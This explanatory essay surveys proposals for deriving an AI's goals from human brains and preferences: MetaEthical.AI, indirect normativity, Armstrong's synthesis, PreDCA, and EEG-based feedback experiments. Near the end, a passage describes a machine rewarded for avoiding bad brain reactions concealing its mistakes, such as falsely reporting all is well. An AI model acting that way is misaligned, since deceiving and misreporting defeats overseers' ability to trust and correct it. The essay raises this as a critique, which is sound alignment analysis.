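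Lewis later found a way to rely less on the interpreter's opinions. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he says that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and turns to others of Karl's kind. If a state's usual role in humans is what matters, a state that leads most people to choose salad could be a desire for salad in Ruth, even if it rarely affects what she eats. This also allows for mistakes, which Kripke's sceptic said could not be explained by dispositions. But many people have Ruth's problem with cake, and if most of them give in, the state's usual role would not show that giving in was a mistake.

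Appealing to shared assumptions is the most useful reply in practice, because they exclude nearly every account of a person's values that would lead a machine to do something monstrous. These assumptions are also physical facts in a way, since they are in the brains of the people who hold them. An investigator could try to find them by scanning everyone, but would need some assumptions to interpret the scans and a reason to defer to the assumptions the scans revealed. That reason is easy to give when everyone agrees, as they do that Ruth wants to go on breathing, but much harder to give in the case of the man who wishes he were not attracted to men. His congregation and its critics could study the same perfect scan of his brain, apply the principle of charity with equal care, and still disagree. The congregation would conclude that he values his faith and that his attraction is a temptation,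 while the critics would conclude that he values love and that his wish to change comes from fear.

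## What steps would turn a complete brain model into a standard of right action?

A machine with a perfect scan of this man's brain would need instructions for deciding every point on which his congregation and its critics differ. The most detailed attempt to write such instructions is MetaEthical.AI, a program released in 2019 by June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the term, lists variables and rules for how each depends on the others, which makes it possible to work out what would have happened if one variable had been different.

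Ku's late 2019 outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes how to turn this model into a goal for a machine. The machine finds the beliefs and preferences in each brain and works out what they refer to. It then corrects each person's preferences by that person's own standards, restates them as preferences about the world, and merges everyone's into one ranking of outcomes.

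### From neurons to beliefs and preferences

The first step replaces a description in terms of neurons with a decision algorithm, a description in terms of preferences and credences (degrees of belief). Let *f* be the rule that takes a brain from one state to the next, *g* the rule that does the same for the algorithm, and *h* the translation from brain states into states of the algorithm. For every brain state *b*, Ku requires in effect that

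*h*(*f*(*b*)) = *g*(*h*(*b*))

We can let the brain run for a moment and then translate its new state, or translate its current state first and then run the algorithm. Both should give the same result. Suppose Ruth's brain is in a state that translates as "believes there is cake in the fridge and wants some", and it moves to a state that sends her hand to the fridge door. If the new state translates as "decides to open the fridge", and the algorithm reaches the same decision from the same belief and desire, the translation works in this case. It also has to work for states that Ruth will never be in, a requirement Chalmers used to exclude the rock.

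The equation would always hold if *h* sent every brain state to a single state of the algorithm, but the algorithm would then explain nothing. Ku therefore wants the algorithm to explain as much as possible and to compress the brain's causal rules. A toy brain of 20 neurons, each on or off, has just over a million states, and a table of what follows each one would take about 21 million bits. An algorithm that produced the same transitions in a few thousand bits would be a much better description. Ku also wants the credences to obey the laws of probability and the choices to serve the preferences, a form of charity that counts against the strangest accounts of Ruth.

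These conditions can conflict. Interpreting Ruth as giving in to temptation makes her seem less rational than interpreting her as saving face, but it may fit her circuits better. The program has to weigh rationality against fit, and nothing in Ruth's brain determines how much weight each should get.

A commenter on a later talk by Ku asked who would find a description in terms of desires the better explanation. A being that could track every particle in Ruth's brain would predict her better than any psychologist, without mentioning beliefs or desires. Ku holds that a physical state really is a desire if it plays the right role, whether or not a more intelligent being would mention it. That is a good defence of the reality of desires, but it doesn't settle who decides which role is the right one. The commenter would have the machine model people by those people's own standards of what counts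 as wanting something.

### What the symbols refer to

So far the machine has worked out that Fred ranks one symbol above another, but not that the first means a diamond. Ku starts with the simplest symbols, which refer to sensations. A symbol that becomes active whenever Fred sees a certain sparkle refers to that sparkle. Other symbols get their meanings by combining these logically and causally, as in "whatever causes this sparkle and also scratches glass". Ku thinks the machine should assign such meanings only if they explain the brain better than sensations alone would. If Fred loses interest in the sparkle on learning that it came from a hologram, he probably wanted whatever usually causes it.

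Another objection is that a system's goal may depend on facts outside it. A thermostat's metal spring bends with the temperature and closes a switch, but nothing inside the device shows whether the switch turns on a heater or an air conditioner. Much like Fodor, Ku answers that the head contains the function that fixes what a term refers to, and Ku's starting assumptions supply the world to which that function is applied. The machine could therefore find the right boy for the mother who would die for her son, if her concept of him is something like "the boy who caused these memories". That description would still pick him out if someone swapped the two boys tomorrow.

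### Correcting people by their own standards

People have preferences about what to value and how to decide, which Ku calls higher-order. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve but believes that hatred never justifies killing. In Ku's scheme, Fred's rational utility function is the one he would reach by making better decisions according to his own higher-order preferences, without "unrelated distortions of value". These distortions are changes to his values that have any other cause, such as noise, bias or mere association.

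Ku first tried to extract the criteria and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The later version simulates all possible continuations of a person and combines their utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's higher-order criteria and if it is still recognisably the same agent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the machine scores each of these from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. Marta, who smokes and wants to quit, might have three possible futures:

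- She thinks hard about her father's death and stops wanting cigarettes. This has likelihood 0.3, scores 0.9 on her criteria and 0.9 on being the same agent, and so gets a weight of 0.243.
- She makes friends with heavy smokers and stops caring about her health. The scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, for a weight of 0.096.
- A head injury removes her craving along with much of her personality. The scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, for a weight of 0.009.

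The first future gets about 70% of the total weight, although the second is twice as likely.

A commenter on the outline asks how the machine could tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and adds that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku replies that only the person's own criteria are relevant, and that there are probably no norms that apply to all agents. Ku's theory doesn't specify what a person's criteria are, but Ku unofficially suspects that they amount to some kind of reflective equilibrium, in which someone has adjusted their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree.

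This is consistent, but in a hard case the verdict depends on which criteria a person treats as most basic. If the religious man's most basic standard is obedience to scripture, his wish to lose his attraction to men will remain after the correction. If he cares more about not letting fear rule him, it may not. Another commenter worries that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games around them, some of which make people want to protect their views from further reflection. Ku regards the effects of status games as biases that the procedure avoids. But a wish not to reflect is itself a higher-order preference, so the machine could discount it only if another of the person's own criteria overruled it.

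### When a concept does not fit the world

The machine now has to restate each person's preferences in terms of what exists. It can't simply aim for the brain states that go with satisfaction, because people want certain things to happen, and a drug could produce those brain states without making those things happen.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this step is hard even for a perfectly rational person. He models the person as choosing the act *a* with the highest value of

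E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

where *X* stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world, *u* is their utility function and do(*a*) means that they intervene to perform *a*. Most of the variables are latent, which means the person infers them and never observes them directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent in this sense. Yet people care about the true values of these variables and not about their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out.

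Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank a world low when they notice a news photograph of mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer worlds where genocides stay out of the news. If the AI instead described its planned actions and asked people to rank those, they would have to predict the consequences with their own models of the world. Those models may lack the necessary concepts, just as a medieval farmer's would lack the concepts needed to predict the effects of genetic engineering.

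A more basic difficulty is that some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. If a woman wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that wish. An AI that adopted her model of the world would make bad predictions, and one that used a better model might have no input for her utility function. Wentworth thinks many concepts are less vulnerable to this problem. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree reveals something about the others.

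*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) examines the same difficulty in machines. An ontology here is the set of states and things that a model recognises. A programmer might give a machine the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms as basic objects, leaving the goal without a clear meaning.

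De Blanc's solution is to look for a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. The machine can then value a new state *s* by what it corresponds to:

*U*_new(*s*) = *U*_old(φ(*s*))

Where the correspondence is uncertain, φ gives probabilities and the machine averages over the possibilities. To find φ, an algorithm also looks for a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps so that translating a state, predicting the effect of an action and translating back gives nearly the same result as predicting it directly. The two models' predictions of what the machine's sensors will detect should also match. The algorithm measures mismatches by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another.

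De Blanc tried this on a machine that models its world as a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. The machine then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs matched the two ends exactly, so the machine should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The new middle square corresponded to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third square with probability 0.496. If the goal had been to stand in the old second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

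Human concepts can split in a similar way. A couple promise to drink a toast at the same moment every New Year, and one of them later travels on a spaceship moving at a tenth of the speed of light, 10 light-minutes from Earth. According to special relativity, toasts that are simultaneous as measured from Earth are about a minute apart as measured from the ship. The old state "we drink at the same moment" has become two states, and no timing can achieve both. De Blanc's method might give each of them half the old value. But the couple may care only about each drinking when their own clock reads midnight, or they might be happier to drink on receiving a message from the other. A map that depends only on the structure of the two models can't determine which of these they want, because neither model includes the reason for the promise. Someone responding to *The Pointers Problem* argues more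 generally that how to translate a person's values should depend on that person's preferences.

Ku's proposal is more exposed to this problem than its assumption of a complete world model suggests. The first version of the program takes the world's ontology as given. One reader asks what happens if people's concepts match nothing in the world exactly, and the closest match isn't what they want to refer to.

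### Merging many people's preferences

Ku's social welfare function is supposed to find something like a centre of gravity among people's utility functions. A simple version shows how this could work and what can go wrong. Suppose 13 people rank three uses for a plot of land:

- Five prefer a park, then a library, then a museum.
- Four prefer a library, then a museum, then a park.
- Four prefer a museum, then a park, then a library.

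The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. The first group's ranking is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from the ranking of each of the other eight people, for a total of 16. Every other ranking has a total of at least 18, so the best compromise is to build the park.

Now suppose the machine's model distinguishes a museum with a white door from one with a blue door, though nobody cares about the colour. Every disagreement about the museum then counts twice. The total for the ranking with the park first rises to 28, while the total for library, museums, park is only 27, so the machine builds the library, although nobody's wishes have changed.

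A commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* raised this problem in general terms, noting that the compromise depends on which outcomes the model treats as the same. The commenter also asked how a procedure based on rankings could choose between getting the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku called this a "nice catch" and planned to have people's utility functions rank lotteries as well as outcomes.

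Other social welfare functions have flaws too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all three of these modest conditions: it follows any preference that everyone shares, it decides between two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't let one person dictate the result.

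Arrow's theorem does not apply if the machine adds up numbers that measure how strongly people want things:

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + …

A utility function inferred from choices between lotteries has no fixed scale. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would leave their choices the same, but they would count for ten times as much in a sum of everyone's utilities. Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 treats people equally in one sense, but it gives someone with mild wishes as much influence as someone with desperate ones.

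In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting people's utilities by some measure of intensity and adding them. He notes that many preferences concern other people's behaviour or experiences. A congregation's wish that a man stay celibate would be added to the same sum as his own wishes, and a large enough congregation could outweigh him on how he lives his own life. Ignoring all such preferences would go too far, because they include the wish that strangers have basic human rights. Whoever designs the sum has to make a moral decision about which of these preferences should count, because a brain scan can't determine that.

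### How much of MetaEthical.AI exists

Ku wrote the procedure in setlX, a programming language whose basic objects are sets. Ku says it should all be computable except for shortest-program length, which it uses to measure compression and which a finite approximation could replace. Ku describes the complexity of the computable part as "super-duper exponentially exponential". At the time of one early reply, about 42% of the code's procedures had an automated test. These were mostly the easier procedures, tested on simple cases. The tests revealed bugs, most of them minor, and Ku expects more in the untested parts.

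Readers disagree about how much the scheme achieves. One doubts that anybody knows how to carry out some of the steps and asks how many scientific breakthroughs they would require. When Ku challenged readers to give an example, this reader named the function that maps each brain to its rational self's values. The reader still considers the scheme valuable and later called it the most sophisticated sketch of a human-friendly AI they had seen. Another reader complains that it doesn't explain how to obtain the models of the world and the brains.

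Ku's code gives each step some definition, which most theories of idealisation don't. But a wrong definition can still pass its tests. A programmer can check that the function for "same agent" returns the intended number for Marta's head injury, but not that this number gives the injury the right weight.

### Running the person instead of reading them

Ku's machine uses a theory of belief and preference to read a person's values. It could instead leave the person to work out the theory. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world as how good "I" would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to make that kind of definition precise enough to serve as a machine's goal. The term "indirect normativity", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way to find out what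 is good rather than a list of good things.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains a proposal in which someone defines a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment where that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The machine's utility function is whatever the brain concludes. This defines the function even if nobody runs the simulation. For comparison, the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ is definite, and a mathematician can estimate it even though nobody can calculate it exactly. The machine would estimate the person's conclusion in the same way.

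The definition also doesn't require a finished emulation. One could record a huge amount of data about a person's brain and define the brain as the simplest program that reproduces the data. But the simplest such program could be a model of the whole laboratory, including the scanner, and then it might not be possible to put the brain in a different environment. Two programs could also match every recording but respond differently to centuries alone in a virtual room, because no recording shows how the person behaves there. In the discussion of his proposal, Christiano suggests that a machine that gives more credence to simpler programs may conclude that it is living in a simulation, and may start to reason about what the people running the simulation want.

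The method could still fail even if the definition picked out the right brain. A commenter points out that a village fool would fail at the task, and asks how we know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. Ku objects that the simulation includes all of a person's biases along with their ability to reason about what is right. The simulated people might never get past their moral blind spots, might go mad in their strange surroundings, or might slowly become different people whose values no longer reflect the originals'. The machine would only have to reason about the simulation's result, but if good estimates required vast computing power, it might use up the world's resources to get them.

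*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano formalises how to hand the problem safely to simulated humans but doesn't formalise how to solve it. It proposes an alternative similar to Ku's approach, in which neuroscientists would identify the procedure humans use to make choices, theorists would idealise that procedure by its own criteria, and a machine would adopt the resulting utility function.

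Christiano's approach has the advantage of not depending on a correct theory of what a preference is. Ruth could decide for herself whether cake was a temptation or what she really wanted. But the designer of the virtual room has to decide what she can read, whom she can talk to and when her reflection has gone wrong, and each choice could affect her answer. Deciding whether she is still Ruth after 300 years is the same problem as deciding how much Marta's head injury should count. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

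### Building a utility function from fragments

Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences, proposed a way to address this problem in 2019. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) explains that humans would supply the right assumptions and definitions, and the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences.

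Armstrong's main assumption is that values begin as partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations in a person's mental model that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Mental models are internal to the brain, so two people who behave identically could have different partial preferences. Armstrong admits that nothing in the universe compels anyone to treat these comparisons as preferences. He also needs a way to tell what a mental variable represents, and suggests testing which features of the world it predicts in ordinary life.

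People have only a few of these comparisons in mind at any time, so the machine has to predict how they would answer questions. Because long conversations could create new preferences, Armstrong restricts the machine to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that disturb the person's state of mind as little as possible. The machine then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, weighted by strength.

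Preferences about preferences can change these strengths. Suppose Marta's craving has a weight of 4 and her wish to stay healthy for her daughter has a weight of 3. On these weights alone, the machine should give her a cigarette. If her wish not to crave cigarettes halves the weight of the craving to 2, the machine should put her health first. But such preferences don't always prevail. Armstrong says that a weak wish to conform to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. In the religious man's case, the result would depend on how strong his wish and his attraction were, and on how much the machine let the wish reduce the weight of the attraction.

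The agenda also deals with concepts whose usual features may not occur together in new cases. Someone who prefers "natural" food may associate the word with being healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and the machine could apply these ideas to foods that don't yet exist. This works better for human concepts than de Blanc's map does, because it uses the person's own associations with the word. A commenter doubted that it works for everything, giving the example that people may value the existence of happy conscious beings. Nobody knows how to tell which physical systems are conscious, the commenter argued, so current machine learning could hardly extend this preference to all possible worlds. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this, and said that the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of working out what symbols mean.

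In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. Working through the example made him think there might be a cleaner way to combine these preferences. He has no general treatment for preferences that refer to themselves, such as "I want complexity in my values," which could undermine itself because it is a simple principle.

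Some critics would reject the goal of a single utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as the basic facts about what people want or ought to get, and against treating utility maximisation as the standard of rationality. Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from being a utility function, but he wants one because a self-modifying machine is more likely to keep it unchanged. That reason concerns machines and doesn't support the idea that the sum is what Marta values.

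### Finding the person in the physics

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, wants a machine to find people and their goals in its own physical model of the universe. In an early plan, she thought whole brain emulation was too risky to rely on for this. Her later proposal treats a person as a program that the universe runs. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she published in 2021 that defines what it means for a physical universe to run a particular program.

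To find the program's utility function, the machine considers how well the program does by the standard of each candidate *U*. The score of *U* is roughly

2^(−*K*(*U*)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by *U*)

where *K* is again shortest-program length. Suppose one candidate takes 20 bits to describe, and only one random policy in 2³⁰ does as well by it as the program. Its score is 2³⁰ / 2²⁰ = 1,024. Another candidate takes only 10 bits, but half of all random policies do as well, so its score is 2 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

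The score counts against two of the strange accounts of Ruth. Every policy would do as well as hers if she wanted nothing, and nearly every policy would do better if she wanted the opposite of what she pursues. But the score is higher for accounts on which people succeed, so it favours the account on which Ruth wants the cake. Evidence that she is giving in to temptation would have to come from elsewhere in her behaviour.

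In 2022, Kosoy turned this into a full proposal called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", which she has called physicalist superimitation since 2023. The machine looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It identifies which of them are human and pursues a combination of their utility functions. Nobody has to point to the right brains, but a child born after the machine starts running could not have prevented it, so the child's interests would count only if the precursors cared about them. The 2021 theory also has a restriction that few people would accept in a standard of right action. Its agents can't regard running an additional program as bad in itself, so they could not object to a simulation of someone in agony.

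The table compares what the four procedures take from brains with what their designers have to add.

| Procedure | What it takes from the brain | What the designer stipulates |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEthical.AI (Ku) | Causal structure, beliefs, preferences and higher-order criteria | How to trade rationality against fit; what counts as the same agent; the ontology of the world; the social welfare function |
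| Indirect normativity (Christiano) | A model of one person that can reflect and respond | Whose brain to use; the rule that picks it out from data; the environment and length of the reflection |
| Preference synthesis (Armstrong) | Partial preferences, their strengths and preferences about preferences | That these comparisons are values; which questions to ask; how to scale, extend and add the answers |
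| Physicalist superimitation (Kosoy) | The program a person runs and how well it does by each possible goal | The measure of simplicity; the score for goals; that precursors are the people who count; how to combine them |

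## How far have brain recordings and brain maps come in practice?

Ku's program needs a complete causal model of every adult brain, and Christiano's proposal needs enough data to single out one person's brain. Nobody is close to having either. Researchers can detect some of a person's reactions to what a machine does, predict roughly how a brain will respond to a film, and trace nearly all the wiring in a fly's brain. Most of them were not trying to find out what people value, and it is not obvious how much their results would help someone who was.

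### Detecting that a machine has made a mistake

Most attempts to steer machines with brain signals use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, so EEG shows little about any single neuron, but it registers changes within milliseconds. When people see a mistake, their EEG tends to change in a characteristic way a fraction of a second later. Researchers call this involuntary change an error-related potential.

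In August 2026, the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia published Neural Value Alignment, a method that uses such reactions to correct an AI while it works. It starts from the fact that behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people want. Someone who picks up a cup may want to drink from it or hand it to a guest, and someone who is thirsty may reach for the cup, pick up a bottle or ask for a drink.

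The researchers recorded people's EEG as they watched an AI carry out tasks, and trained a deep learning system to tell two reactions apart. A reward prediction error occurs when the AI has misunderstood the person's goal. (Neuroscientists also use this term for the firing of dopamine neurons, but here it refers to an EEG pattern.) A state prediction error occurs when the AI has the right goal but pursues it in a way the person didn't expect. The EEG shows a distinctive pattern when both errors happen at once.

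Knowing which error occurred narrows the search for a better plan. Suppose a household robot is considering two goals and three ways to pursue each, and it tries one of the six plans. If its owner just says "no", five plans remain. A state prediction error alone would leave only the two other ways to pursue the same goal, while a reward prediction error would leave the three plans for the other goal.

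The team tested this kind of correction in simulation. When the simulated person's goal suddenly changed, a model that used both signals adapted faster than models that used only one or relied on behaviour alone. The method also worked better than existing ones when some feedback was missing. This is evidence that the two signals would be useful to a machine that could read them. It doesn't show how reliably a machine can read them, and KAIST's announcement doesn't include the number of participants or the decoding accuracy.

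The robot in the example also has to have the right goal on its list already, because the signal shows only that a goal is wrong, not which one is right. The goals are small, too. KAIST describes the first signal as a response to misunderstanding a person's "ultimate goal", but its example is quenching thirst. If the cup contains whisky and its owner is trying to give up drinking, a robot that brings it promptly might cause neither kind of error.

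### Robots, cars and film reviews

Other researchers have used brain signals to train a machine instead of correcting it on the spot. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm with seven joints to reach an object among obstacles and carry it to a goal area. The ordinary reward, *r*_env, depended only on success and collisions. They added a term based on *p*, a decoder's estimate of the probability that a human observer would see the arm's last move as a mistake:

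*r*_total = *r*_env + α(0.5 − *p*)

The number α sets how much the brain signal counts. If α is 0.3, a move that looks 90% likely to be a mistake lowers the arm's reward by 0.12, and one that looks 20% likely to be a mistake raises it by 0.09.

Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. With α at 0.3 it succeeded in 37%, but with α at 0.5 the rate fell to 14%. Kim and colleagues think that a high weight amplifies the noise in the EEG and makes the arm too cautious. This fits the fact that the arm had the fewest collisions with α at 0.5, since an arm that hardly moves makes few mistakes for an observer to object to.

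The spread around each of these averages was between 32 and 45 percentage points, which is more than any of the differences between them. The EEG came from an existing public dataset of 12 people watching a robot, so nobody was watching the simulated arm as it learned. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the brain signal with a meaningless one, so some of the gain may have come simply from giving the arm a reward at every step, when the ordinary reward was rare.

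*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to be connected to electrodes during training. The researchers recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual reality simulator and analysed data from 20, after excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. The drivers had to stay close behind a car that braked at unpredictable moments. Their EEG showed a positive wave 300 to 500 milliseconds after the lead car braked, and the wave was larger when they had to brake themselves than when an AI controlled the pedals.

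The researchers then trained a network to predict from pictures of the road whether a driver's wave would be large or small. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If it was equally often wrong about large and small waves, the pictures provided about 0.32 of the one bit needed to tell them apart. During its own training, a simulated car lost up to one point whenever the network predicted a large wave, and 100 points for a collision.

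This car's driving score in the braking task averaged 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for an ordinary reinforcement learner. A third car, which learned from three people's judgements of 2,000 pairs of video clips, averaged 66. In a left turn across traffic, the three cars scored 57, 45 and 49, in that order. The brain-based term seems to help with braking, but its advantage over the video judgements is less certain, because those two braking scores had spreads of 31 and 39 points over five training runs.

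The wave is a response to something surprising or demanding, so the car learned to avoid situations that would startle a driver or make them work hard. That is sensible on a road, but it isn't the same as doing what the driver would approve of. Zhuang and colleagues explain that a surprising event unrelated to the task can cause a similar wave. A parent who sees a son unexpectedly home from the army might produce one too.

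For language models, Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. They trained a decoder on pairs of sentences, along with the EEG from someone reading them, to score the preferred sentence higher. It chose correctly in 82.9% of pairs, compared with 79.3% with the text alone and 75.4% with random noise in place of the EEG. They then used the decoder's choices to tune GPT-2-large, a small language model by current standards, to write more positive reviews. This worked about as well as tuning it on people's explicit ratings.

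The comparison with noise makes this a better test than the robot arm test, and it shows that the EEG added something to the text. But the EEG helped the decoder a little in recognising positive sentences, not the readers' preferences. The readers' task had been to work out the sentiment of single sentences, and the researchers counted the more positive sentence in each pair as the preferred one. Someone who hated a film can still recognise praise for it. The decoder would therefore have treated a reader who enjoys savage reviews like everyone else.

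### Could brain signals solve alignment?

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that reads a person's mental state without any effort on their part. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he describes his team's work as "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want. He also co-founded Zander Labs, which works on such interfaces.

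His case rests on a weakness in current methods. Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, and a rating of two out of five doesn't show which sentence was at fault or why. A signal that tracked the reader's reactions word by word could supply much more detail, and the reader wouldn't have to stop to describe them.

An experiment by Zander himself gives an idea of how far off this is. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) analysed the EEG of 13 students chosen by questionnaire for their egalitarian views. The students read fictional speakers' statements about immigration, racism, gender equality and gay rights, shown one word at a time. The last word determined whether a statement agreed or conflicted with the student's views.

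From 600 milliseconds of EEG, a classifier could tell morally charged words from neutral ones with an average accuracy of 78%, but it could not tell agreement from disagreement. A chatbot with this classifier might detect that its user cared about a topic, but not which side the user was on. This is close to the worst limitation a system that learns values could have, because a system that measures the strength of a preference but gets its direction wrong will do harm in proportion to how much people care.

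Gherman and Zander also tested reactions to factual errors, and their classifier was right 66% of the time. If errors and correct words were equally common and the classifier's mistakes symmetrical, each reading would give less than a tenth of a bit of information. Averaging over many readings helps, and several earlier studies found that the average response to words that offend a reader's morals differs from the response to other words. One of them had Christian participants read statements that euthanasia was acceptable or unacceptable. But a chatbot can usually get only one reading of its user's reaction to a particular sentence.

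Better sensors and more data might solve that problem, but these experiments would still measure, at best, a momentary reaction to an act that the person can see. If a machine abandons its operator's friend and reports that all is well, the operator's brain will show no sign of an error, because the operator doesn't know of one. Ruth's brain might show none when a robot hands her a slice of cake, even if she wishes the next morning that it hadn't. A machine that is rewarded for avoiding bad reactions can avoid them by concealing its mistakes.

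A defender of Zander could have the machine show people its whole plan, including what will happen to the friend, before reading their reactions. This would help, but people would have to understand the plan well enough to react to the right thing. Wentworth's medieval farmer would feel no alarm at a genetic engineering project that was about to ruin his crops. Designers would also still need to decide which reactions count. Engineers who build brain-controlled devices already face a modest version of this difficulty, called the Midas touch problem, in which a device treats a passing thought as a command.

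Electrodes inside the brain pick up more than electrodes on the scalp. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* describes a decoder that reads a monkey's choice from its orbitofrontal cortex and selects that option. It also considers a hypothetical task in which the monkey receives its chosen reward only after the decoder completes a sequence of actions. The monkey's neurons don't specify those actions, so the decoder has to learn which ones achieve the monkey's goal. Learning how to achieve a goal is closer to what people want from a helpful machine than correcting an error is, although the goal here is still one of a few rewards offered in a laboratory.

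### Inferring the brain's objectives

Another approach is to look for what shaped the brain's reactions. Engineers train an artificial network by adjusting it to lower its score on a loss function, a rule that measures how badly it is doing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes, among other things, inferring the brain's own loss and reward functions from data. If researchers knew these, they might be able to build AI systems that learn to care about similar things.

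One way to test a hypothesis about the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network most resembles the brain. Yamins and colleagues did this for vision in 2014 and found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the firing of neurons in a monkey's higher visual areas. This suggested that recognising objects, or something like it, had shaped those areas.

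Later comparisons have made the inference look weaker. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 networks with human fMRI data. Networks with quite different training objectives predicted brain activity about equally well when other factors were the same. The set of images a network had learned from mattered more.

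The usual way of scoring such networks helps to explain this. Let *X* be a table of a network's activity, with a row for each picture and a column for each artificial neuron. Researchers look for weights *w* that make *Xw* as close as possible to the brain's responses, and then test the same weights on new pictures. Now suppose that a second network, trained for another purpose, has activity *XA*, where *A* is a reversible mixing of the columns. With the weights *A*⁻¹*w*, it makes exactly the same predictions:

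(*XA*)(*A*⁻¹*w*) = *Xw*

In the simplest version of the method, no amount of brain data could then distinguish the two networks, or the objectives that produced them. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem with behavioural data. Researchers can reduce the problem by using stricter measures of resemblance and comparing how networks and animals learn, as well as the results of that learning.

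Others work backwards from behaviour to a reward function, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) applied it to mice exploring a maze, some of them thirsty, and let the inferred rewards change over time. This is more realistic than assuming fixed rewards, since a mouse that has just drunk has less reason to go back to the water. Their method still requires an assumption about how well mice plan, and most of the disagreement about the values of a person like Ruth is over how well she plans.

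Even if this work succeeded, we would still have to find out what a person wants, because a system need not want the objective that shaped it, as people's indifference to their own genetic fitness shows. We could discover that the visual areas develop to recognise objects without learning what a person hopes to see. Finding the inherited reward circuits that Byrnes describes would be more useful, because they help to explain why people come to love their children or fear disgrace. But what a particular person has come to love is in the learned part of the brain, and a researcher would need a much more complete record to find it.

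### Worms, flies and a speck of mouse cortex

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers usually preserve the tissue, cut it into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every nerve fibre from one slice to the next. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its errors.

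White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. In 2024 the FlyWire project completed one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly 1/500 of the volume of the whole brain, with more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before mapping it, the project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in that piece of cortex while the mouse watched videos.

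The images of a similar fragment of human cortex, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. A human brain is around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. The finished map would be far smaller, but making it would still require taking all of those images.

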